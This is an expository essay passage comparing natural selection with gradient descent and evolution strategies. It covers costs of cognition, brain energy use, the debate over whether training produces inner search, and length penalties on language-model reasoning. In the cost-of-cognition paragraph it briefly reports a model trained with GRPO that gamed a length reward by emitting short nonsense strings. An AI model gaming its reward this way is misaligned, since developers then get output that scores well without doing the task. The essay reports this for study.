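The last two conditions can be replaced by the assumption that recombination, the shuffling of genes between parents, thoroughly mixes the population. None of the conditions holds exactly in nature, because DNA is made of discrete letters, competitors affect one another's fitness, and populations sometimes split into species.

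A more basic objection is that the result is almost unavoidable. If a process depends only on fitness very close to its current position, the gradient is the only direction it can follow. Nearly any such process will therefore follow the gradient on average, though it may behave quite differently in other ways.

Gradient updates differ from the selection model in their noise. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a **batch**, a small random sample of the training data. If two parameters respond to the same examples, the errors in their updates are correlated. In the selection model, random mutations change each parameter independently.

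The equivalence supports applying the cost inequality to small changes. If the local slope, with costs included, leads toward more optimization, natural selection and gradient descent should both tend to move that way. But the equivalence can't support predictions that depend on large mutations, the pattern of the noise, or a population with several strategies.

### Feedback, half-built mechanisms and reachability

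When a bird starves, its death affects all of its genes together, and only comparisons across many birds can separate the harmful genes from the rest. Gradient training computes a separate derivative for every parameter, which takes a few times as much computation as a forward pass.

Comparing gradient descent with an **evolution strategy** (ES) shows how much that information helps. An ES trains a network without derivatives. It makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, scores the copies, and moves the original toward the ones that scored well. For a block of parameters with *m* rows and *n* columns, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the variance of the gradient estimate from one scored copy as proportional to *mn* + 1. In a 1,000 by 1,000 block, the noise is therefore still about as large as the gradient after averaging over a million copies.

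Reinforcement learning is in between. The reward may be a single number for a whole answer, which doesn't show which steps of the reasoning helped. But the training algorithm can still calculate how each parameter affected the probability of that answer.

Gradient descent also changes many parameters at once, which helps it build mechanisms that need several parts. Suppose a procedure has two parts, with strengths *a* and *b*. Its effectiveness is proportional to *ab*, and its loss is ½(1 − *ab*)². If both strengths start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent at first increases each by about 10% per step, and each reaches half its full value after about 43 steps.

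Under selection, a mutation that doubles one part of the same mechanism raises *ab* from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and lowers the loss by only about 0.0001. If that reduction translates directly into relative fitness, chance can easily outweigh it in a population of a few thousand. If both parts start at exactly zero, gradient descent also gets stuck, because changing either one alone has no effect on the loss. A mutation that happens to change both at once could still succeed, though.

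The jellyfish's bias and sensor are another such pair. In the earlier environment with *γ* = 0.5, if sensing carries no penalty, a jellyfish with a bias of −2 and a discrimination of 0.1 does slightly worse than jellyfish that always flee, so they would displace it. Gradient descent has no rival population. From the same starting point, it would improve the sensor while making the jellyfish slightly more prone to flee. Once the bias reached −2.2 and the discrimination 0.5, the jellyfish would do better than one that always flees. Gradient descent can therefore improve a half-built mechanism that selection would eliminate, as long as each small change helps.

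Recombination partly makes up for selection's disadvantage. Without it, two useful mutations in different individuals compete, and one may be lost unless it arises again in the other's descendants. Sexual reproduction can combine them in one descendant, though it can also separate genes that work well only in combination. Gradient training doesn't need a separate step to combine improvements, because updates from different examples all change the same parameters.

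Natural selection and gradient descent both lack foresight, so each can fail to reach a better solution. If every route to a general procedure first makes performance worse, gradient descent may stay with a collection of simple rules, even when the procedure would work better and need no more resources. Large random changes can sometimes get past this barrier, as can genetic drift in a population. The survival of a simple rule in a network or an animal therefore doesn't prove that the alternative needed too many resources.

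### How small an advantage can count

The fourth prediction was that selection stops at rules that are good enough. It might stop because of the cost of cognition, or because of **genetic drift**, the random change in how common a gene variant is due to chance differences in survival and reproduction. If a variant's relative advantage is below about 1/(2*N*ₑ), it is nearly neutral, meaning that whether it spreads or disappears depends largely on drift. *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would drift equally fast. It is often much smaller than the number of animals alive.

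In the baseline winter, Bayesian and reserve-based foragers differed in survival by 0.04%. If this means 0.04 percentage points and 60% of birds survive, the relative advantage is 0.0004/0.60, or about 0.0007. In the table, a bird with two copies of the Bayesian variant is assumed to have this advantage, and a bird with one copy half of it. The standard formula then gives the chance that a new variant takes over.

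| | *N*ₑ = 500 | *N*ₑ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly neutral below | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| An advantage of 0.0007 is | Nearly neutral | Well above the threshold |
| Chance of taking over, compared with a neutral variant | 1.4 times | 13 times |

In the smaller population, the reserve rule could persist even if Bayesian updating caused no extra deaths. In the larger one, selection can favour Bayesian updating, although any single new copy has less than a 0.1% chance of spreading to the whole population. If the machinery for Bayesian updating caused just four extra deaths per 10,000 birds, that would cancel its advantage in both populations.

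Drift would also eventually stop the jellyfish's sensor from improving. With the earlier payoffs and a sensor that uses no energy, all the remaining errors together reduce fitness by less than 1/(2*N*ₑ) once discrimination reaches about 6.2 for *N*ₑ = 500, or 7.8 for *N*ₑ = 10,000. The sensor's energy use is a much tighter limit for this jellyfish, since it stopped improvement at 2.8 in the earlier example.

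Gradient training has a noise floor too, because each batch is a sample of the training data. In the simplest case, where the loss is a parabola and the step size *η* is small and constant, a parameter fluctuates around its best value. This raises the average loss by about *ηv*/(4*B*), where *v* is the variance of the gradient across examples and *B* is the number of examples in a batch. Batch size therefore acts somewhat like effective population size. Developers can lower the noise floor by using larger batches or by shrinking the step size toward the end of training.

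Small gains can also add up when each is smaller than the noise in a single update. If a parameter's true slope is 1/100 of the noise in each update, its steady movement overtakes its random movement after about 10,000 steps, because steady movement grows in proportion to the number of steps and random movement only with the square root of that number. Selection on a trait that depends on many genes can build up small gains in the same way, but an individual variant may disappear before its advantage matters. A long training run with plentiful data should therefore accumulate gains that are too small to persist in a modest animal population.

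That conclusion is weaker when feedback is sparse. A developer counting surviving birds would need about 12 million simulated winters per policy for the 0.04-point difference to equal two standard errors. A network that learns only from whether the bird lived could miss the advantage of Bayesian updating for much the same reason that a small population would. If the developer instead calculated exact survival probabilities with dynamic programming and trained on those, the difference would be visible immediately.

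### Training the same network both ways

Evolution strategies (ES) train a network by a process closer to selection, so the result can be compared with gradient training. The comparison is imperfect because ES combines information from all the copies of the network into one updated network instead of letting individual copies reproduce. The experiments below provide evidence about how the training processes behave, but they didn't test whether the trained networks used rules of thumb or general procedures.

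Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, began with simple two-parameter landscapes. With large mutations, ES crossed a stretch of zero reward that stopped an ordinary gradient follower, because some of its mutated copies landed on the far side. When there was no reward on the far side, ES stayed where it was. On a path that narrowed as it rose, however, ES with large mutations stopped early, while the gradient follower reached the top.

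Both results follow because ES maximizes the average score of the whole cloud of mutated copies. Suppose there are two bell-shaped peaks, one with a height of 1 and a width of 0.1, the other with a height of 0.8 and a width of 1. If the mutations have a standard deviation of 0.2, a cloud centred on the narrow peak averages 0.45 and one centred on the broad peak averages 0.78. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the narrow peak gives the higher average. Biologists call the corresponding advantage of broad peaks in organisms with high mutation rates "survival of the flattest".

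Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk. Networks from ES withstood random parameter changes much better than equally good walkers from a gradient-based method. They also withstood these changes better than walkers from a genetic algorithm that used the same kind of mutation but didn't maximize the cloud's average score. If a general procedure needs more precise parameter settings than a crude rule, large mutations should favour the rule even when both take the same resources to run.

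More recent experiments use language models with billions of parameters. The usual gradient-based method for comparison is **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. One common test is Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

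Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained seven models on Countdown using evolution strategies (ES) with only 30 mutated copies per update. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a gradient-based method. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but reached at most 0.5% with GRPO.

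Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two small models and four tasks. Two models appear in both studies' Countdown results:

| Model | ES (Qiu) | GRPO (Qiu, best) | ES (Abdi) | GRPO (Abdi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
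| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the two studies' ES results almost agree, but their GRPO results differ by 23 points. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how each team set up GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest the GRPO implementation, the training settings and the evaluation method as possible causes. Neither study shows that one kind of training is generally better.

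Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the methods on a model with about 4 billion parameters, using 200 training examples for each of four tasks. When they trained the model separately on each task, the accuracies were close:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
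| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

After 100 steps on Countdown, ES had moved the parameters about 87 times as far as GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space are flat, meaning that small movements along them barely affect the task score, so nothing opposes the random mutations there. They predict a squared distance of *α*²*Td*/*N*, where *α* is the step size (0.00075), *T* the number of steps (100), *d* the number of parameters (about 4 billion) and *N* the number of mutated copies (30). This gives a distance of about 87 units, and the measured distance was 87.3.

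This also helps explain how 30 copies can be enough to train billions of parameters. On a simple sloping landscape, according to the formula that Hoy and colleagues derive, less than a hundred-millionth of each step's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest is nearly all noise, but most of that noise doesn't harm performance on the task, and the small useful part adds up over many steps.

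The random walk is the closest counterpart here to neutral drift. When an organ no longer affects an animal's survival, mutations accumulate in it and it can decay, even if keeping it has no disadvantage. Idealized gradient descent, however, leaves unused parts of a network unchanged because their gradient is zero. A procedure could therefore remain in a network long after it stopped being useful for the task, unless the developers add something to the training that removes it.

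Drift that is harmless to one task can damage another. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on all four tasks in turn, its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The pattern reversed on a test of following instructions, where the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a clearer decline. As ES training on Countdown continued, accuracy on an older common-sense task fell about 10% below its best level, even after performance on Countdown had stopped improving.

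Larger populations reduce the noise. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,048,576 mutated copies by building each mutation from far fewer random numbers than there are parameters. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* implies that this shortcut adds only about 0.4% to the sampling variance for a 1,000-by-1,000 block of parameters. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that ES approaches the ordinary gradient update in very large networks if the mutation to each parameter shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of parameters. This condition limits the overall size of the mutation, which can be large across billions of parameters even when each change is tiny.

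In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues imposed something like a cost of cognition. They rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, without checking whether its own answer was right. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. ES reached similar rewards without the penalty or the nonsense. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because ES averages scores over mutated copies of the model, so a trick that works only at one precise setting of the parameters scores badly. If they are right, two training methods can respond differently to the same cost of cognition, and a cost model that includes only that cost would miss the difference.

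## Energy in brains and computation in networks

Natural selection and training can reduce the use of a resource only if that use affects which systems they favour. For animals, energy is the obvious example. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. In early childhood, the brain's share of energy use can reach half.

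An organ that uses as much energy as the brain has to bring large benefits, but each decision may still use little energy. The evolutionary argument depends on how much energy an animal could save by thinking less.

### What an hour of thought uses

Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that estimate the brain's energy use from its glucose uptake and blood flow. They concluded that goal-directed tasks raise energy use by only about 5% above rest. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, or about 350 kilocalories a day, so an hour of concentration uses less than one extra kilocalorie.

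Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, a review that has not yet been through peer review, reach a similar conclusion from measurements at several scales:

| Where researchers measure | Increase during a mental task |
|---|---|
| Brain regions involved in the task | Rarely above 25% for glucose and oxygen |
| Whole brain | Usually no more than 5%, though single studies range from no effect to about 10% |
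| Whole body | About 1% |

The increase is smaller at larger scales partly because other regions become less active. These include the default mode network, a group of regions more active when a person is resting than when focused on the outside world. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka also examined the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. In the laboratory, professional players did not use significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest.

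A resting brain uses so much energy because its neurons have to maintain a voltage across their membranes and most of them keep firing. Some of this firing may protect the cells from toxic by-products of their metabolism. When mice go hungry, the neurons in their visual cortex fire as often as before and save energy by holding their resting voltage less steady.

*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) attributes a larger share to thinking, with about 80% of the brain's energy use going to its baseline and about 20% to operating costs that vary with demand. The two estimates may be compatible, because if mind-wandering also draws on that 20%, starting a task would redirect much of the energy and raise the total only slightly. On either estimate, most of the brain's energy use is in effect a capacity cost, because the animal can't avoid it by not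 thinking.

### Which evolutionary models this weakens

The jellyfish model is unaffected because its only cost is for capacity. In the winter forager model, the cost per step makes more sense as the upkeep of the machinery than as the effort of each decision.

This finding is a problem for models in which an animal that can use either a rule or a calculation uses the rule to save energy. A bird that can update probabilities might save almost no energy by relying on how full it is for an hour instead, whereas a lineage that lost the machinery for updating would save the energy needed to maintain it in every generation. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka therefore suspect that selection acts more strongly on how brains are built than on how readily animals use them. If so, energy may help explain which mechanisms a species has, but not which one an individual uses on a given occasion.

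A 5% increase in the brain's energy use during concentration could still matter when food is short. At that rate, twenty days of continuous concentration would use an extra day's worth of brain energy. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey argues in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* that people evolved to conserve energy because it was scarce.

The evidence also comes mainly from humans and rodents, while the animals in the two models are a bird and a jellyfish. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka leave open whether thinking takes as little energy in other groups of animals. Forming long-term memories can make insects less likely to survive a food shortage, and Otto and colleagues describe fruit flies that stop forming such memories when they starve. These findings concern learning, which requires the animal to make new proteins, and may be weak evidence of how much energy it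 needs to use what it has already learned.

### Energy as a limit on design

In *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, Haueis and Colaço (2025) argue that models of the mind should take metabolism into account. They suggest that researchers can reject models that need more energy than a brain can supply, and can use what is known about metabolism to develop new ones.

This is compatible with the 5% finding, because a limited energy supply can shape a brain's design even if using the finished brain takes little extra energy. According to Quanta Magazine, neurons could distinguish one another's messages at rates of up to about 250 signals per second, but they average about 4. Firing rates below 10 per second carry the most information per unit of energy. A model of memory that required most neurons to fire 200 times a second would therefore be implausible, even if recalling one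 more fact took very little energy.

The brain's wiring also saves energy. Jamadar and colleagues note that long-distance communication can take up to 35 times as much energy as local computation, and that most of the brain's connections are short. LMU's summary of Haueis and Colaço's work, *Considering metabolism in cognitive models*, gives the example of thick nerve fibres, which are faster than thin ones but transmit less information per unit of energy.

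Such limits favour any method that suits slow, sparse signals and short connections. That could include some forms of run-time optimization, so the limits don't by themselves favour rules of thumb. They also don't carry over to artificial networks. In *Thinking Takes Energy*, a press release by Nienhaus (2025), Haueis describes machine learning as "unconstrained by biology" and expects it to follow different paths.

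### The cost of not doing something else

People avoid hard thinking even though it uses so little energy. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that other researchers couldn't replicate the main evidence for some psychologists' earlier proposal that self-control depletes the brain's glucose. That evidence was a finding that people performed better after consuming glucose.

Another explanation is that mental effort feels unpleasant because of its **opportunity cost**, the value of the best alternative use of the limited mental resources it occupies. Otto and colleagues describe a reason these resources are limited. Sharing mental representations between tasks helps a person learn faster and generalize better, but the tasks then interfere with one another if the person attempts them together.

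They test the idea against the N-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. People find the task more effortful as *N* rises, and some will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. Suppose that letting the mind wander is worth 10 units an hour. If the 2-back and the 3-back both prevent it completely, each has an opportunity cost of 10, and they should feel equally effortful. If instead the 2-back takes up 60% of the person's capacity and the 3-back 90%, the opportunity costs are 6 and 9, which fits what people report. Otto and colleagues object that the explanation works only with a suitable definition of opportunity cost, which the theory doesn't provide.

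Deciding takes time that an animal could use for something else, whatever causes the feeling of effort. A bird that takes a minute to choose a feeding site loses a minute of feeding and may be exposed to predators while it chooses. A model can therefore still include a penalty for each decision, provided that the penalty represents lost time and missed opportunities more than energy.

### A fixed amount of arithmetic

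A large computing cluster can draw about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times the power of a brain. The training loss normally doesn't include energy use. Even if it did, a standard network could do little to reduce it, because a forward pass takes as much arithmetic for an easy question as for a hard one, and a layer that contributes nothing to the answer still has to run and uses almost as much energy.

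The computation a network uses, like the energy a brain uses, changes little with the difficulty of the task. But selection acted on both the benefits of larger brains and the energy needed to maintain them over many generations, while developers usually fix a network's size before training begins. The computation required by that size is then constant during training, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent does not reduce it.

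Some designs are exceptions because the amount of computation they use depends on the input. An early-exit network can produce an answer from an intermediate layer and skip the remaining layers when that answer seems reliable. A network with adaptive depth can use more layers, or repeat the same ones more often, for harder inputs. Training directly favors using fewer layers in these networks only if the loss or reward also penalizes the extra ones. Models that write out their reasoning in tokens also vary the number of passes through the network.

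### Why a fixed budget might discourage search

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, concludes that gradient descent does not favour search, even though a network can use all its available computation without penalty, which might seem to favour it. He is responding to Hubinger and colleagues' argument that pressure for short descriptions favours systems that optimize internally.

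His first premise is that gradient descent chooses among programs that all have the same computing budget. He imagines a network with at most 50 steps that must happen one after another, and 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Training then searches for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits.

The second premise is that search uses computation and memory that could have supported a better direct policy, one that goes from the input to an action without comparing alternatives. Vendrov imagines a network that can do 5 billion operations in total. Suppose it plays chess and needs 50 million operations to evaluate one position, so it can evaluate 100 positions. With about 30 legal moves on each turn, looking at every move and every reply would produce about 900 positions, so the network can't complete even this shallow search. A direct policy could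 use all 5 billion operations to recognize patterns in the current position.

Vendrov mentions AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, as a strong player that very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before acting. AlphaZero, another game-playing program, considers tens of thousands of positions when its network runs with a separate search procedure. Its programmers supplied that procedure, so AlphaZero is not evidence that gradient descent would build one.

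The third premise is that gradient descent selects only weakly, if at all, for short descriptions. Human programmers like short programs because their time is valuable, and the shortest solution is often a search. For example, a program could sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The instructions are very short, but sorting ten different items this way would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A network with billions of parameters already has room for a long description, so Vendrov thinks it benefits too little from a short one to justify the computation that search requires.

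He concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than many people believe, and that the result might be a diffuse collection of heuristics instead. His argument is a version of opportunity cost. With no direct charge for computation, the inequality between benefit and cost becomes

*B*(search within budget *K*) > *B*(direct policy within budget *K*),

where *B* now stands for performance on the training measure. The cost of search moves to the benefit side, because computation spent on comparing candidates is no longer available for anything else. If this is right, a larger budget should make search more likely, much as cheaper thinking does in the evolutionary models. But a direct policy also improves with a larger budget, so the change need not favour search in every task.

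Vendrov notes that the conclusion doesn't cover control, in which a system compares the current state with a desired one and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does. A network could therefore pursue goals without searching. He also notes that search could win in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. A direct policy has no shortcut there, so search carries little or no penalty, and even a weak preference for short descriptions could be enough to favour it. He adds that evolution may have favoured search more strongly than gradient descent does, because a genome has much less room for a long description.

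### Search that evaluates only a few candidates

John Wentworth replied that critics of inner search often imagine an inefficient kind, in which a system generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines search by its function, as a process that takes any of a wide range of problems or goals and returns a plan that does well. People planning a trip to the shops first find a free hour, because time is scarce, and then choose a shop near where they will be, rather than comparing thousands of complete trips.

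Wentworth's first argument is that a system can generate its own heuristics by a general method. The best-understood one is **problem relaxation**, which works as follows:

1. Ignore some of the problem's constraints.
2. Solve the easier problem that remains.
3. Use that solution to decide where to look in the full problem.

Ignoring a maze's walls makes the shortest route to the exit a straight line. A searcher can then explore first from the points closest to the exit in a straight line. If one corridor ends 3 metres from the exit and another 12, it tries the closer one first, although a wall may force it back. The same method works for other destinations in the maze, and ignoring constraints in this way, called relaxation, also works for problems other than mazes.

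Good heuristics reduce the computation needed in the chess example. If the network considers only the 3 most promising moves and the 3 best replies to each, it evaluates 9 positions instead of 900. Those 9 evaluations take 450 million operations, or 9% of the budget, plus the operations needed to pick out the promising moves.

Second, he argues that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, and finding a way to Sacramento is another route-finding problem. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can solve both, so a system that breaks problems into parts benefits from one general procedure it can reuse.

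In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov accepted the first argument and wrote that it had made him substantially more inclined to expect efficient forms of search despite the extra computation. He thought the second argument applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly on their own earlier results. A transformer runs each layer once per pass, so within a pass it would need a separate copy of the procedure for each level of recursion. But generating text token by token creates a loop, which a model can use to return to a subproblem.

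Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what counts as search. Vendrov wouldn't call a process that weighs a few dozen possibilities and relies mostly on abstraction very search-like, but Wentworth considers it the usual way humans search. Under either description, it is run-time optimization, which Vendrov's argument doesn't rule out. Whether comparing a few well-chosen candidates improves the answer more than spending the same operations on a direct policy depends on the task, and neither of them tested it.

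### Few steps in a row

The fixed budget limits how many operations can run in sequence, as well as their total number. A participant in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that current networks are biased toward procedures with few serial steps, while evolution would accept a mutation that led to ten million serial steps if they used little metabolic energy. Selection acts only on the result of such a process, but gradient descent has to trace the effect of each parameter through all later steps, which is impractical for a process as long and complicated as the growth of a brain.

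Suppose a procedure has 1,000 steps, and each needs the result of the one before. A network that can do only 100 steps in a row can't complete the procedure in one pass unless it finds a shortcut, even if it can do billions of operations in parallel. This constraint differs in kind from the one in the evolutionary models, where a large enough benefit justifies any cost, because training can't add a layer to the network however much that would reduce the loss.

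Time also limits how many serial steps an animal can take, since long deliberation can be fatal when a predator is close. But an animal with more time can often keep thinking, whereas a network limited to one pass has to produce its output from whatever it has computed by the last layer.

### Adding an energy cost to artificial networks

Researchers can also add the missing energy cost to a simulation. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke did this in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, using simulated foragers on a 20-by-20 grid. Each forager gained a point for eating food, lost one for eating poison, and had to tell them apart by colour. An episode lasted 100 steps and contained one to four seasons, each with its own colours for food and poison.

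An evolutionary algorithm altered the layout of the networks over 400 generations, with 150 foragers in each. Every forager also practised for 1,000 episodes, using a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning, but its offspring didn't inherit what it had learned. In half of the experiments the energy cost was the same for every network. In the other half it was

cost per step = 0.01 × (network size ÷ 254),

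where size counts connections and all units except the inputs, and 254 is the size at the start. A network of the original size lost 1 point per episode and one twice as large lost 2. Doubling in size therefore paid off only if it brought in more than one extra item of food per episode.

The size-dependent penalty led to smaller networks in all four environments. Heesom-Green and colleagues detected no significant difference in how well the foragers ate, although 20 runs per condition may have been too few to detect a small one. The unpenalized networks had evidently grown larger than the task required, which fits the idea that selection trims machinery only when it carries a penalty.

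Networks in the four-season environment ended up smaller than those in environments with one or two seasons when the cost was applied, but the number of seasons made no significant difference to network size without it. Heesom-Green and colleagues attribute this to foragers finding less food when there were more seasons, which left them less energy to support a large network. But foragers in this simulation never starve, and the cost is subtracted from their score, so network size should depend on how much *extra* food a larger network obtains, not on how much the forager finds in total. Extra size may have been less useful in the harder environments.

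The experiment also separates the two levels of selection. A forager couldn't change the size of its network while it practised, and every episode had the same length, so gradient-based learning couldn't change how much energy the network used. Only the evolutionary algorithm, which compared networks of different sizes, could select for lower energy use.

Heesom-Green and colleagues measured how well each network balanced specialized groups of units against communication across the whole network, but they didn't examine whether the smaller networks used simpler decision rules. Networks that evolved with the energy cost generally scored lower, but networks that evolved with random fitness values showed much the same relationship between size and score. The simpler structure was therefore probably a by-product of smaller size.

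The task gives little reason to expect a change from optimization to rules. A colour that marked food in one season never marked poison in another, so a fixed list of good and bad colours was enough to tell food from poison. The networks also had no memory, so they couldn't build up an estimate of the current season during an episode.

Penalties on connections raise the same difficulty. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq recalled that his group's experiments had linked such penalties to broader optima, which are solutions that still work after small changes to the parameters. He also mentioned biology papers in which connection costs lead to modularity, where the wiring is divided into fairly separate groups. Neither result shows that a network has stopped comparing options, since its wiring can be modular or tangled whether it searches or follows a rule of thumb. A direct test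 would need a task in which comparing options improves the score, a penalty that rises with the amount of comparison, and new situations in which a fixed rule and a comparison lead to different actions.

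## When training or deployment puts a price on thinking

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the amount of computation it uses varies from one decision to the next, unlike in a single forward pass. The model can stop after 50 tokens or continue for 20,000, and every extra token takes time, electricity and money. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, note that the computation grows faster than the length of the text, because a transformer relates each new token to all the earlier ones.

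When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning took 50 tokens or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. Developers usually cap the length, but below the cap, extra tokens don't reduce the reward unless the reward function penalizes them.

### The price at which thinking stops paying

The simplest reward with such a charge is the length penalty introduced earlier:

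*R* = correctness − *λ* × tokens,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *λ* is the price of a token. Suppose 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning raise a model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92 on easy problems and from 0.20 to 0.60 on hard ones. On easy problems, the extra reasoning stops paying when *λ* reaches 0.02/2,000, or 0.00001. On hard problems, it stops paying at 0.40/2,000, or 0.0002.

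| Price per token (*λ*) | Charge for 2,000 tokens | Net gain on easy problems | Net gain on hard problems | Where long reasoning pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.39 | Everywhere |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | −0.18 | +0.20 | Hard problems only |
| 0.0003 | 0.60 | −0.58 | −0.20 | Nowhere |

The same penalty on thinking can therefore produce different behaviour on different problems, if the model can tell them apart. Suppose half the problems are easy and *λ* is 0.0001. Compared with a model that never reasons at length, one that always does earns only 0.01 more per problem, while one that does so only on the hard problems earns 0.10 more. So training should favour recognizing difficulty, and a rule of thumb might be enough to do this.

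Real models can choose among many lengths. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found in *L1* that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of reasoning length, so each doubling added about the same amount. If accuracy is *a* + *k* ln(*n*) after *n* tokens and the penalty per token is *λ*, the reward is highest at *n* = *k*/*λ*. For example, if each doubling adds 5 percentage points, the best length is about 720 tokens at a penalty of 0.0001 and 7,200 at a tenth of that penalty. A higher penalty then shortens the reasoning gradually, without an abrupt switch from calculation to a rule. Similarly, a higher metabolic cost made the jellyfish's sensor stop improving sooner.

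This reward also penalizes thinking that leads to a wrong answer, so if a model has no chance of solving a problem, its best response is to give up immediately.

### Three ways of charging for length

Arora and Zanette penalize length only in correct answers. Their reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − *αf* for a correct one, where *α* sets the strength of the penalty and *f* rises from 0 to 1 with length. They measure length in standard deviations from the average length of the model's correct answers to the same problem.

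The penalty per token therefore varies. Near the average length, it is about *α* divided by four times the standard deviation of correct answers' lengths. If *α* is 0.2 and that standard deviation is 100 tokens on an easy problem, each extra token reduces the reward by about 0.0005. On a hard problem with a standard deviation of 3,000 tokens, the reduction is a thirtieth as large. In the earlier example, if short and long answers are one standard deviation below and above the average, the penalty for long reasoning on easy problems outweighs its benefit once *α* exceeds about 0.05. On hard problems, the benefit is greater at every setting the formula allows, since *α* must stay below 1. An animal's neurons, by contrast, don't use less energy per signal when a problem is hard.

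Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models on 3,200 mathematics problems for about 100 reinforcement-learning steps, then tested them on GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), MATH (harder problems) and AIME (a competition for strong secondary-school students). With *α* at 0.1, the larger model's average answer on MATH shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With *α* at 0.2, its answers on AIME shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%.

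Answers to MATH and AIME problems also became shorter when Arora and Zanette trained with *α* at zero, so the length penalty didn't cause all of this shortening. Compared with that training, an *α* of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME. The models saved the most tokens on the easy problems, as the inequality predicts, though the formula also penalized each token less on problems where answer lengths varied more.

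Aggarwal and Welleck told the model in the prompt how many tokens to use and subtracted 0.0003 from its reward for each token by which it missed the target, so an answer 1,000 tokens too long or too short lost 0.3. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. It scored about 1% below the same model trained without length targets, mostly because of lower scores on AIME. Training it further to treat the target as a maximum, with a bonus for correct answers that stayed under it, closed the gap. This version varied its length with the difficulty of the problem and often used as little as half as many tokens.

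*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of a model's answers to the same problem. The shortest correct answer earns a bonus of 0.5 and the longest a penalty of 0.5, with the rest in between. Wrong answers can receive a penalty but not a bonus. The team phases in these bonuses and penalties gradually because applying them from the start slowed learning.

That delay has a parallel in the jellyfish model, where even a small energy requirement could stop a crude sensor from becoming established, although a better one would have been worth the energy. Long reasoning may likewise need time to become useful enough to outweigh the penalty on it. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes another project that limited the reward for short answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

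### When the stated price is not the effective price

The worked example assumes that training responds to rewards in proportion to their size. This assumption fails for GRPO, which takes a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to an easy problem, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 3,000. If the penalty per token, *λ*, is 0.0001, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. After GRPO rescales them, the short answers score +1 and the long ones −1. If *λ* is a thousand times smaller, the rewards are 0.9999 and 0.9997, but the rescaled scores are still +1 and −1. As long as every answer in the group is correct, any penalty above zero pushes the model equally hard toward short answers.

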